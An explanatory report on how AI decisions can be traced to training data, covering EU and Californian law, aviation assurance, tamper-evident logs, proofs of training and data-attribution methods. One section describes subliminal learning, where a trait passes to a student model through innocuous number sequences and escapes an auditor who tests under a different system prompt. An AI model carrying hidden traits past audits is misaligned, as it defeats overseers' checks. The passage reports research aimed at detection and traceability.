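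An older right in Europe's data protection regulation lets people affected by a significant, fully automated decision demand meaningful information about "the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted those words in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose after a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

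The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might tell a person how much a change in their data would have changed the outcome. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's interests against the company's.

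If the bank uses a cut-off of 34 and refuses the applicant, whose income is 30, it can truthfully tell her that it would have approved her at 35. This is useful and probably provides much of what the Court had in mind. But the explanation changes her income while keeping the rule fixed. A causal account would change the training data instead, and would show that a different tie-break, or one borrower fewer, would have got her the loan at the same income. The Court's suggestion doesn't cover this kind of change, though she might care about it because it bears on whether the bank should have used the rule to decide her case.

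### California's training-data law

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video, to publish a summary of the data they trained on. The summary must cover a dozen topics, including the sources or owners of the data sets, how the data sets serve the system's purpose, the number and types of data points, and any copyrighted or personal material. It must also give the dates of collection and say how the developer cleaned the data and whether some of it was synthetic.

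This is one of the few development records that anyone can read, but it is brief. The summary can be high-level, and the number of data points can be a range. An artist might learn that a developer used a collection containing her pictures, but not whether the pictures affected any output. The law doesn't apply to the bank's loan tree or Rotterdam's model, since neither generates content. The AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

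### Requirement tracing in safety engineering

Engineers who build safety-critical software use "traceability" in an older sense. Azarang quotes the definition in ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard for software development. There, traceability is how far people can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tests, especially where one item precedes another.

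DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, shows how tracing works. Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew when fuel falls below 500 kilograms. Engineers break this requirement down into software requirements, write code that compares the fuel reading with 500, and write tests with readings just below and just above. They record a link at every step. A reviewer can then follow the links from the requirement to its code and tests, or from the number 500 in the code back to the requirement and the safety analysis behind it.

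Backward tracing guards against code that serves no stated purpose. Engineers derive tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If some code remains unexercised, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

A learned threshold can pass these checks, but they don't explain why it has the value it has. For example, the loan tree might be required to misjudge no more than one in ten of the past borrowers. Engineers can correctly link the cut-off of 26 to that requirement, but they could link a cut-off of 34 to it just as correctly. Two tests, with incomes of 20 and 40, exercise both branches of the code and pass under either cut-off. A test with an income of 30 would distinguish the two, but the engineers have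 no requirement that determines the right answer for 30, which is why they needed to learn the rule from data.

A model that contains a learned threshold can have a parent requirement, but the threshold's particular value does not, because other values would also meet the requirement. The same is true of the millions of learned values in a neural network. The network's code mostly repeats multiplication and addition, so a few inputs can exercise nearly all of it and reveal little about what the network has learned.

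### What learning assurance puts in place of the missing link

The AI Act largely leaves aircraft to aviation law, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative for learned components, called *learning assurance*. EASA describes it, in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024, as planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the system performs as required, and that it copes with inputs it was not trained on.

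The method traces requirements to the data instead of to the learned numbers. For example, engineers building a camera system that recognises runways first define its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it must work, such as types of runway, weather and light. From this they derive requirements for the data, such as enough images of wet runways at dusk. They then check that the data sets meet those requirements, and record each item's origin and every processing step it goes through. If the system fails at dusk, an investigator can look up whether the engineers required dusk images and whether they got them.

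Developers also document the type of model, the training algorithm, the settings and the results, and they test the trained model on data kept apart from training. Statistics can turn such a test into a guarantee of sorts. For a finished model and n independent test cases from the conditions in which it will operate, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(true error rate differs from test error rate by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

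With 10,000 cases and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0007. An engineer who measures an error rate of 3 per cent can therefore be very confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent. This supports a requirement about the model's overall performance, but it doesn't justify any single threshold, since two models with different thresholds could both pass.

EASA's guidance gets closer to the origin of the rules where it says applicants should analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, which means checking that small changes in the training data don't change the resulting model much. The loan tree would fail this check badly, because one more repayment at the top of the income scale moves its cut-off from 26 to 34. An engineer who ran the analysis would discover that the cut-off depended on a tie, even if she had never looked for one. The analysis is a coarse causal experiment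 on training. If the model proves stable, she learns that no small change mattered much, but not which parts of the data produced its rules.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which draw on the paper.

An industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is meant to supply the detailed process. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have worked on it jointly since 2019, and it was still a draft at the end of 2025. The first edition covers models that stop learning before they enter service. In the drafts, engineers write a complete description of the trained model, build the airborne software from it, and verify the software against it. A reviewer can then trace a number in the code to the same number in the model description, which restores the lower half of the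 traceability chain. For the upper half, the reviewer has the data requirements, training records and test statistics, but these don't explain why the number has that value.

### The texts compared

| Text | Decision log | Development record | Causal account of training | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department's principle (2020) | Not named | Methods, data sources, design documents | No, though it requires "appropriate understanding" | Policy; not repealed, but absent from the 2026 strategy |
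| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | Yes, on a generous reading | Data sets and processes | No | Voluntary |
| NATO principles (2021) | Not named | Sources and procedures, in general terms | No | Political commitment |
| EU expert group's guidelines (2019) | Yes | Data gathering, labelling, algorithms | Expected as a benefit of the records | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 11 | No | Data, labels, training methods, design choices and reasons | No, but regulators can get the data to attempt one | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
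| AI Act, Article 12 | Yes | No | No | Binding from the same dates |
| EU data protection law, as read in C-203/22 | An explanation of one decision | No | No | Binding |
| California's AB 2013 | No | Public summary of training data, for generative AI only | No | Binding since January 2026 |
| DO-178C | No | Links between requirements, code and tests | No training to explain in hand-written software | Accepted route to approval |
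| EASA's learning assurance | Yes, for monitoring in service | Data requirements, data origins, training process | Partly, through stability analysis | Guidance; formal rules in preparation |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Not its main subject | Data, training and a description of the trained model | No | Draft at the end of 2025 |

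## How far do records of data and training close the gap?

Most of the rules above call for some kind of development record, and engineers have built several kinds of tools for keeping one. The table lists five, from coarsest to finest, each with an example entry for the bank's loan tree.

| Kind of record | What a reader can look up | Example for the loan tree |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or model card | What the data or model is, and what its makers intend it for | Ten past borrowers; for small personal loans only |
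| Lineage graph | Which files, programs and people an item came from | The tree came from a training run on a file of ten rows |
| Experiment tracker | Which settings gave which results | One question: one error. Three questions: no errors |
| Event-level audit trail | What changed, when, and who approved it | The credit committee approved version 1.0 in November |
| Log of training examples | Whether, when and how training used one record | The borrower on 28 was in the training set |

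### From datasheets to audit trails

A *model card* is like a datasheet for a finished model, and usually includes test results. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes both as snapshots, because people tend to compile them by hand for a particular release. If the bank retrained its tree in January, a card from November would describe a model no longer in use.

A *lineage graph* links each item to the things it came from. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a common vocabulary for such graphs. It distinguishes entities (such as a file or a model), activities (such as a training run) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). The loan tree, for example, is an entity. The activity that generated it was a training run, which used a file of ten rows and a copy of scikit-learn, and the agent responsible was an analyst. An engineer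 can follow the links backwards from a model to its data, or forwards from a faulty file to every model that depends on it. But somebody has to record the links at the time. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of 95 publications, that a language model's parameters do not link back to its training data by default.

*Experiment trackers* such as MLflow and Weights & Biases save the settings, code version, data version and scores of each training run, so that developers can compare and repeat runs. A tracker could show that the bank's analyst also tried a tree with three questions and chose the simpler one, but it usually wouldn't show why the analyst chose it or who agreed.

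An audit trail records such decisions in sequence with the technical events. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint reaches the risk team months later, the team has to piece together records from several tools and email threads to work out which version was running, what instructions it had, and who had approved it. The software library that accompanies the paper records every fine-tuning run, change of settings and approval as a line in one file, and each approval must name the person responsible, the reason and the scope. The paper notes that such trails offer "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation".

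The bank could keep all five kinds of record and still have no entry for the loan tree's tie, because the tools record only the inputs and outputs of calls to scikit-learn. The records are probably most useful for letting an investigator repeat the training and examine the steps inside it.

### Logging every training example

FG-Trac, which Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) describe in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, follows individual examples through training. It keeps five logs:

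- The *user mapping log* replaces each person's identity with a digest.
- The *training role log* notes whether an example went into the training, validation or test set.
- The *modality attention log*, which is optional, applies to models that combine different kinds of data, and notes how much weight each kind received.
- The *sample contribution log* holds influence scores, which estimate at chosen checkpoints how far one example helped or hindered the prediction for another.
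- The *training action log* holds times, model versions, computing costs and the main events of the run.

A training role log would have preserved the division between training and test cases that Amsterdam could not reproduce. FG-Trac would have helped less in Rotterdam, because its records begin when data enter the system and would not show how the city had chosen the people in its training data. Its influence scores also depend on gradients, which indicate how a network's parameters should change to reduce its error. Rotterdam's trees had no such parameters, so the city could have kept the role and action logs but not the scores.

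Anyone who can edit a log can falsify it, so FG-Trac makes its logs *tamper-evident*, which means that an outsider can detect later changes. Suppose a log has four entries. The software computes a digest of each, h₁ to h₄, then a digest of each pair, and then a digest of the two results:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The last of these is the *Merkle root*. If someone changes one character in the third entry, h₃ changes, and so do h₃₄ and the root. FG-Trac publishes the root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the operator can't rewrite unnoticed. To check the third entry, an auditor needs only that entry, h₄ and h₁₂. She recomputes the root from them and compares it with the published one. In a log of a million entries, she would need about 20 digests. A patient could check the entries about himself without seeing anybody else's, because the check uses only digests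 of the other entries.

The library from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* uses a simpler arrangement, a chain in which each entry's digest also covers the previous digest. Outside publication matters here too, because someone who controlled the only copy could alter an entry and recompute all the later digests, or delete the last ten entries, and the chain would still pass its check. If an outsider held a copy of the latest digest, they could detect either change by comparing it with the chain.

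### What the logging cost

Chen and colleagues tried FG-Trac on a standard set of small photographs and two sets of brain scans, one from autism research (ABIDE) and one from research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD-200).

| Data set | Examples | Seconds per epoch, without logging | Seconds per epoch, with logging | Size of log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 60,000 | 9.31 | 9.47 | 1.2 GB |
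| ABIDE | 871 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 1.1 GB |
| ADHD-200 | 582 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.5 GB |

Accuracy hardly changed on any of the three. On the photographs, the logging added less than 2 per cent to the training time, but on the brain scans, training took between two and a half and three times as long. Prediction time did not change, because FG-Trac does not compute influence scores at that stage.

The photograph log takes about 200 bytes per picture per epoch. FineWeb, a collection of web text for training language models, holds up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes up 44 terabytes, according to Hohensinner and colleagues. If its documents average 1,000 tokens, a log of one pass at 200 bytes per document would take about 3 terabytes, which any large developer could store. The influence scores would be much harder to scale up, because the resources they need grow with the number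 of both parameters and examples.

Chen and colleagues also show what a person in the data could learn from such a system. A participant in ADHD-200 could find out which set their record was in, the last epoch that used it, and that the model gave 53 per cent of its attention to the brain scan and 47 per cent to details such as age. The record positively influenced the model's predictions for 22 other participants and negatively influenced those for 36. The net influence score was 7,486.968, which has no everyday unit, and the participant can't tell from it whether anyone's prediction would have been different without their record.

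### Whether the record was true

A matching Merkle root proves that nobody has altered the log since its publication, but not that the log was true or complete at that moment. Had Rotterdam protected its records this way, they would still have contained the language code 0 that the city could not explain. Chen and colleagues say that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who bypass the logging or suppress entries before the software computes the root.

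Publication makes some deceptions harder because it ties a log to a date. If a company had published the root of its real log during training, a substitute log it produced after an erasure request would not match that root. To pass off a false log, the company would have had to prepare it before the request.

It is hard to measure how often records are false or incomplete. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. In 87 per cent of their organisations the system recorded some information automatically, and 47 per cent also kept manual records. Sixteen per cent had found problems in their records, such as missing details or inconsistencies that nobody could reconcile. Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to evade record-keeping or pushed back against it. One described colleagues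 who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Publishing digests of the records continuously would have captured both changes, but publishing them only at audit time would have protected the falsified figures.

In optional written answers about what their organisations had recorded while building a system, thirteen respondents mentioned how the system operated or how people used it, and one mentioned data sources. The survey's respondents came from a paid online panel, most had no more than five years' experience, and many of their systems may not have involved machine learning. The survey shows that these problems occur in ordinary organisations, but it is weak evidence of how common they are among AI developers.

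### Proofs of training and attested hardware

A company that does not want to show an auditor its data or parameters can use a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince her that a statement about them is true without revealing them. In a *proof of training*, the company first publishes *commitments*, which are codes that fix the data and the model without disclosing either. It then proves that a stated algorithm, run on the committed data, produces the committed model. The auditor checks a short proof instead of repeating the training.

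Researchers have built such proofs for decision trees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines cryptography and AI, describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves, without revealing the tree or the data, that a developer trained the tree under a fairness constraint. A similar proof for the loan tree would show that the ten rows and the stated code produce a cut-off of 26. The bank could also prove that the second bank's ten customers produce the same tree, so the proof shows that certain data are enough to produce the tree but doesn't show that the bank used them.

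For neural networks, the main obstacle has been computing time. Liang, Guo and colleagues note in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that the first practical protocols, from 2023, handled little more than logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network with eleven layers of weights. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

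The proof takes less computation if training changes only a small part of the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. Each step takes between 17 and 31 seconds to prove, depending on the number of extra weights, so 10,000 steps would take about two days at best. An auditor can then check the final proof on a laptop in about a fifth of a second. The proof covers only the fine-tuning, not the much longer original training.

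Liang and colleagues reach larger models by proving a model's test score instead of its training. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and the company commits to the model's parameters. The auditor then chooses the test texts, so the company can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the company proves the committed model's score. In benchmarks of the main operations involved, this took between 41 and 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover training, even though "PoT" in the system's name stands for proof of training. An auditor could use the system to confirm that a model meets a safety threshold, or to look for signs that it has memorised a given text. Proving the whole training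 of a language model remains, in the researchers' words, "prohibitively expensive".

*Attested hardware* requires less computation than a proof of training. Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area of memory, compute a digest of that program, and sign a statement about it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the program also computes digests of its inputs and outputs, an auditor who trusts the manufacturer can learn which code ran, on which data, and which model came out. The chip runs the ordinary program without proving every multiplication, so this approach can work for models far too large for a proof of training. Much of the overhead comes from encrypting data on its way in and out. Chen and colleagues suggest that such hardware could stop an operator from switching FG-Trac off, though they haven't yet combined the two.

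Either approach can fail because of a flaw in the chip or the proving software. Even when both work perfectly, they certify only the computation, not the facts behind it. For example, a processor would correctly attest that a hospital algorithm had learned from medical costs, but an auditor would still have to realise that cost was a poor measure of illness.

### A preference learned from numbers

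Suppose an investigator has a true and complete record of training, down to the last example. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training examples that have no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. For wolves, it works like this:

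1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love wolves.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about wolves.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts and 100 answers to each.

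Before this training, the model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. Afterwards it named them in up to 50.4 per cent.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on when teacher and student started from the same base model, and generally did not otherwise. Their explanation is that a student which starts with the teacher's parameters and learns to copy its numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other ways, while copying the same numbers does not have this effect on a model with different parameters. The training data alone therefore do not determine what a model learns from them, and an investigator who reads all 10,000 examples will find nothing about wolves.

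Even with the same base model, the result depends on technical settings. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a method that keeps a model's original weights W₀ and adds a small learned adjustment:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

Here B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the adjustment, and r, the *rank*, limits its complexity. The kind of training data is the same in every column below.

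| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that name wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The results differed for other animals. The preference for cats was strongest at LoRA rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while there was no effect for dolphins at any rank. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

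It also depended on the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. The 50.4 per cent comes from students trained and tested with the same prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen, its real name. With no system prompt in the test, the figure was 12.9 per cent. Students trained at rank 8 with a prompt that called them ChatGPT named wolves 97.9 per cent of the time under that prompt and 0.9 per cent of the time under the Qwen one. An auditor who tested such a student under the wrong prompt would conclude that it had no unusual tendency to name wolves.

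Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, and so an unreliable way to pass traits between models. This makes the danger seem less serious, though their evidence comes from small open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't say what method that service uses. The fragility also makes traceability harder, because two student models with nearly identical records can end up with very different preferences.

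Good records would still help. A lineage graph that included the teacher and its instructions would give an investigator a reason to test the student for a preference for wolves, which she would never get from the numbers. She would have to run the student to find out whether the trait had passed on, and she would need both models to explain it. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the effect to the points in the sequences where teacher and student would have predicted different numbers. The effect vanished when the researchers left those points out of training. The cause was therefore in the data, but researchers could find it only by comparing the two models.

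### What developers disclose

Outsiders rarely get records of this quality. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

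The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers made many indicators stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. A Brazilian news report, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), rightly advises caution about the fall for this reason. But companies have become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies it approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before.

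The companies scored lowest on training history. They averaged 15 per cent on the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subjects, and eight of the 13 scored zero. Their average for disclosing how they acquired the data was 31 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three of the 34 indicators that cover data, computing power and other inputs to training. Seven companies disclosed which other models theirs derived from, which an investigator would need to know to suspect subliminal learning. Only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train its model.

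The index counts what companies tell the public, so a low score doesn't mean a company keeps poor records. A regulator with the right to demand documents might find much more. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that some companies may regard their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage.

Models that anyone can download are not necessarily better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Outside that group, there are exceptions. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model with the data and training code, and *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* cites the OLMo models for their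 detailed documentation of data sources, filtering and training settings.

Records this full let an outsider change one thing about a large model's training and train it again, as the investigator did with the loan tree. IBM estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Finding out how the model would have turned out without one of its data sources would require a new run at roughly $2 million, and the same again for the next source.

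## Can the effect of a training example on a decision be calculated?

Retraining a language model at a cost of $2 million to learn the effect of one web page is impractical, and such a model may learn from billions of pages. Researchers therefore look for ways to calculate this effect without retraining, called *training data attribution*. Each method gives a training example an *influence score*, which estimates how removing the example or changing its weight would affect a chosen output. The output is usually a prediction, but it can also be the strength of a mechanism inside a network. The loan tree takes almost no time to retrain, so retraining it gives exact answers to compare with the estimates.

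### Removing one borrower at a time

The simplest measure is *leave-one-out influence*. An analyst trains the model on all the data, trains it again without example z, and subtracts:

influence of z = (output without z) − (output with all the data)

The output for the applicant on 30 is the estimated chance of repayment, and the applicant is approved if it is above one half. With all ten borrowers in the training data, the estimate is 0.83 if the software breaks the tie by choosing the lower cut-off, 26, and 0.17 if it chooses the higher one, 34.

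| Borrower removed | New cut-off | New estimate | Influence if ties go to 26 | Influence if ties go to 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 16, 20 or 24 | 34 | 0.20 | **−0.63** | +0.03 |
| 28 | 34 | 0.00 | **−0.83** | −0.17 |
| 32 | 26 | 1.00 | +0.17 | **+0.83** |
| 36, 40, 44 or 48 | 26 | 0.80 | −0.03 | **+0.63** |

Bold figures mark removals that reverse the bank's decision. Removing the borrower with an income of 12 leaves nine borrowers, among whom a cut-off of 26 has a weighted impurity of 6/9 × 0.278 = 0.185 and a cut-off of 34 has 5/9 × 0.32 = 0.178. This breaks the tie in favour of 34, so the bank refuses the applicant. The approval therefore depended on a defaulter with less than half the applicant's income. Removing the borrower with an income of 48 does not change the approval.

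If ties go to the higher cut-off, the effects of removing these two borrowers are swapped. The applicant is initially refused, and removing the borrower on 48 reverses that decision, while removing the borrower on 12 does not. No removal produces a new tie, so the retrained trees are the same under both conventions. Only the initial decision differs, but that changes all ten scores. An influence score therefore depends on both the example and the training procedure, including how the code breaks ties.

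Single scores can also mislead about groups. Suppose the analyst removes the borrowers on 12 and 48 together. Both cut-offs then have an impurity of 0.2, so they tie again, 26 is chosen again, and the estimate is 0.80. Adding the two single scores would have predicted 0.17 and a refusal. Yet the paper on the attribution method *STRIDE* (2026) notes that the main families of fast methods assume a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that ranking examples by single scores ignores such interactions and counts near-duplicates more than once. Leave-one-out, by contrast, undercounts duplicates. If fifty documents teach a model the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a score near zero.

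*Data Shapley*, a method borrowed from game theory, accounts for interactions between examples by averaging an example's effect over every possible subset of the others. This takes 1,024 subsets for ten borrowers and would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

All these measures vary the rows of the data and leave everything else unchanged. If an analyst looked for the source of the hospital algorithm's racial gap by removing patients one at a time, she would find only small effects, because the remaining rows would still use cost as the label.

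### One training run or many

If the software broke the tie between 26 and 34 at random, as it does with ties between features, the applicant on 30 would be approved in half of all training runs and refused in the other half, and the average estimate would be 0.5. Removing the borrower on 12 would make the estimate 0.20 in every run, and removing the borrower on 48 would make it 0.80.

| Borrower removed | Effect in a run where 26 won | Average effect over many runs |
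|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.63 | −0.30 |
| 48 | −0.03 | +0.30 |

The borrower on 48 made hardly any difference to the run in which 26 won, but halves the applicant's chance of approval across runs in general. Both figures are correct, because the first is the example's effect on a particular model and the second is its average effect across models trained this way.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express the difference as two parts of an attribution method's error. If f is the output of one run, and f̂ is the method's prediction, then

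average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average f)² + variance of f

A better method can shrink the first term, but no method that looks only at the data can remove the second, which comes from chance in training. In the random version of the loan tree, f is 0.83 or 0.17, so its variance is 0.11, and this error remains even with the best possible prediction, 0.5. Ilyas and Engstrom make the variance zero by fixing every source of randomness, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, and call the resulting task *single-model attribution*. An analyst who repeats it for many random seeds can average the results to answer the question about reruns, but the average does not show what happened in any one run. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* criticizes scores based on retraining for the same reason, since they are identical for every model that an algorithm produces.

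An average also leaves out how much the runs differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats training as a draw from a range of possible models and examines how an example changes the whole range. Removing the borrower on 12 lowers the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.20 and makes every run agree.

An applicant who disputes a refusal needs to know how a training example affected the particular model that refused her, while a bank deciding whether to buy the same data for next year's model needs to know the example's average effect across models.

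### Influence functions

An *influence function* replaces retraining with calculus. Suppose θ stands for the model's parameters, R(θ) for its average error on the training data, and L(z, θ) for its error on example z. Give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means ∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

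H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. With n training examples, removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the output f changes by approximately

(1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last gradient measures how the error on z changes with each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the error surface is flatter, and ∇f converts the parameter change into a change in the output.

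The four hospital patients, who stayed 2, 4, 9 and 9 days, provide a simple check of the formula. If the model predicts the same number θ for every patient, with error ½(θ − y)² for a stay of y days, training sets θ to the average, 6. Here H is 1, and the gradient for the two-day patient is 6 − 2 = 4, so the formula predicts that removing this patient raises θ by 4/4 = 1, to 7. The true new average is 7.33. With 1,000 patients, the formula would be off by only 0.1 per cent of the change.

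The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the minimum moves smoothly when an example's weight changes. Simple statistical models such as logistic regression usually meet these conditions. Large neural networks often don't, because their error surfaces have many low points and developers stop training before the model reaches one. The Hessian is also enormous, with 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion parameters. EK-FAC, a widely used method, approximates it layer by layer. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues compress each gradient by random projection. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), earlier work found that practical influence functions can track roughly how a finished model would respond to a change in an example's weight while staying close to its present state, rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

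A tree violates the smoothness condition. If the analyst lowers the weight of the borrower on 12 by any amount, however small, the tie breaks and the cut-off jumps from 26 to 34. If 26 had been better by a clear margin, a small change in the weight would have left the cut-off at 26.

### Sums over checkpoints

TracIn measures the influence of a training example z by following it through training instead of starting from the finished model. Its ideal form assumes that each training step uses one example, and defines the influence of z on a test case as the total drop in the test case's error over the steps that used z. The influences of all the examples therefore add up exactly to the drop in that error over all of training.

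Real training uses batches, so TracIn estimates the drops from gradients at saved checkpoints. A step of size η on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), which lowers the error on the test case by about η times the product of the two gradients. Summing over checkpoints gives

influence of z on the test case = Σ_t η_t ∇L(z, θ_t) · ∇L(test, θ_t)

A positive score here means that z helped. Suppose training of the one-number hospital model starts at θ = 0, with η = 0.1, and the test case is a nine-day patient. A step on the two-day patient scores 0.1 × (−2) × (−9) = 1.8, and the real drop in error is 1.78. Once θ has reached 6, a step on the same two-day patient scores 0.1 × 4 × (−3) = −1.2, because it now moves the prediction away from nine. The sum therefore depends on when training used the example, and the finished model does not record that.

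TracIn adds up pushes without asking whether they last. In this model, each later step of size 0.1 shrinks an earlier push by a tenth, so after 50 steps about half a per cent of it remains. A more careful family of trajectory methods multiplies each push by what later steps do to it:

change in test error ≈ η ∇L(test, θ_final) · [Π_t (I − η_t H_t)] ∇L(z, θ)

The product runs over every step after the one that used z. In the hospital example each factor is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

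### Retraining on random subsets

*Datamodels* rely on real retraining. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, notes the output of each, and then fits a second model that predicts the output from the list of included examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) calls this second model a *metamodel*. In its simplest form it is a sum,

f(S) ≈ β₀ + Σ β_i, over the examples i in subset S

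and β_i is the influence score of example i. The scores describe averages over subsets and random seeds, not one run. Park and colleagues write that methods effective on neural networks had required training thousands of models, which is why they built TRAK. STRIDE tries to reduce the number of measurements by assuming that only a small fraction of examples matter for any one prediction. If so, a technique called compressed sensing can recover the scores from fewer measurements than there are examples.

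### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, calculates the derivative of an output with respect to every example's weight, through every step of training. It starts from the finished model and works backwards:

1. It computes how the output would respond to a small change in the final parameters.
2. It goes back one step and works out how much each example in that step's batch affected the output through the update.
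3. It computes how the output depends on the parameters before that update, and repeats until it reaches the start.
4. It adds up each example's contributions.

If s_t is the state of training after t steps and w_i the weight of example i, the sum is

∂f/∂w_i = Σ_t (∂f/∂s_(t+1)) · (∂s_(t+1)/∂w_i)

where the last factor covers only the direct effect of the weight on that step. Removing an example takes its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is minus this derivative. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for robots, explains that the program keeps some checkpoints and reruns the updates between them when it needs a missing state.

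Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets containing 1 per cent of the data, retraining, and comparing the predicted errors with the real ones. They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for earlier methods. It scored 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions got worse when they removed as much as 20 per cent of the data, because MAGIC relies on a straight-line approximation that holds only near the original data.

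The calculation takes three to five times as much computation as the training run and must be repeated for each new output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that reduce this computation. One backward pass can measure any weighted mixture of outputs, so the programs estimate the scores for all the outputs from a limited number of well-chosen mixtures. The best mixtures for recovering the scores differ from the best ones for predicting the results of retraining, so the paper presents a program for each purpose.

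MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which doubling a tiny change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change's effect. Many standard training routines don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary steps at the start can be enough to fix this, but MAGIC then can't calculate the effect of the data used in those steps.

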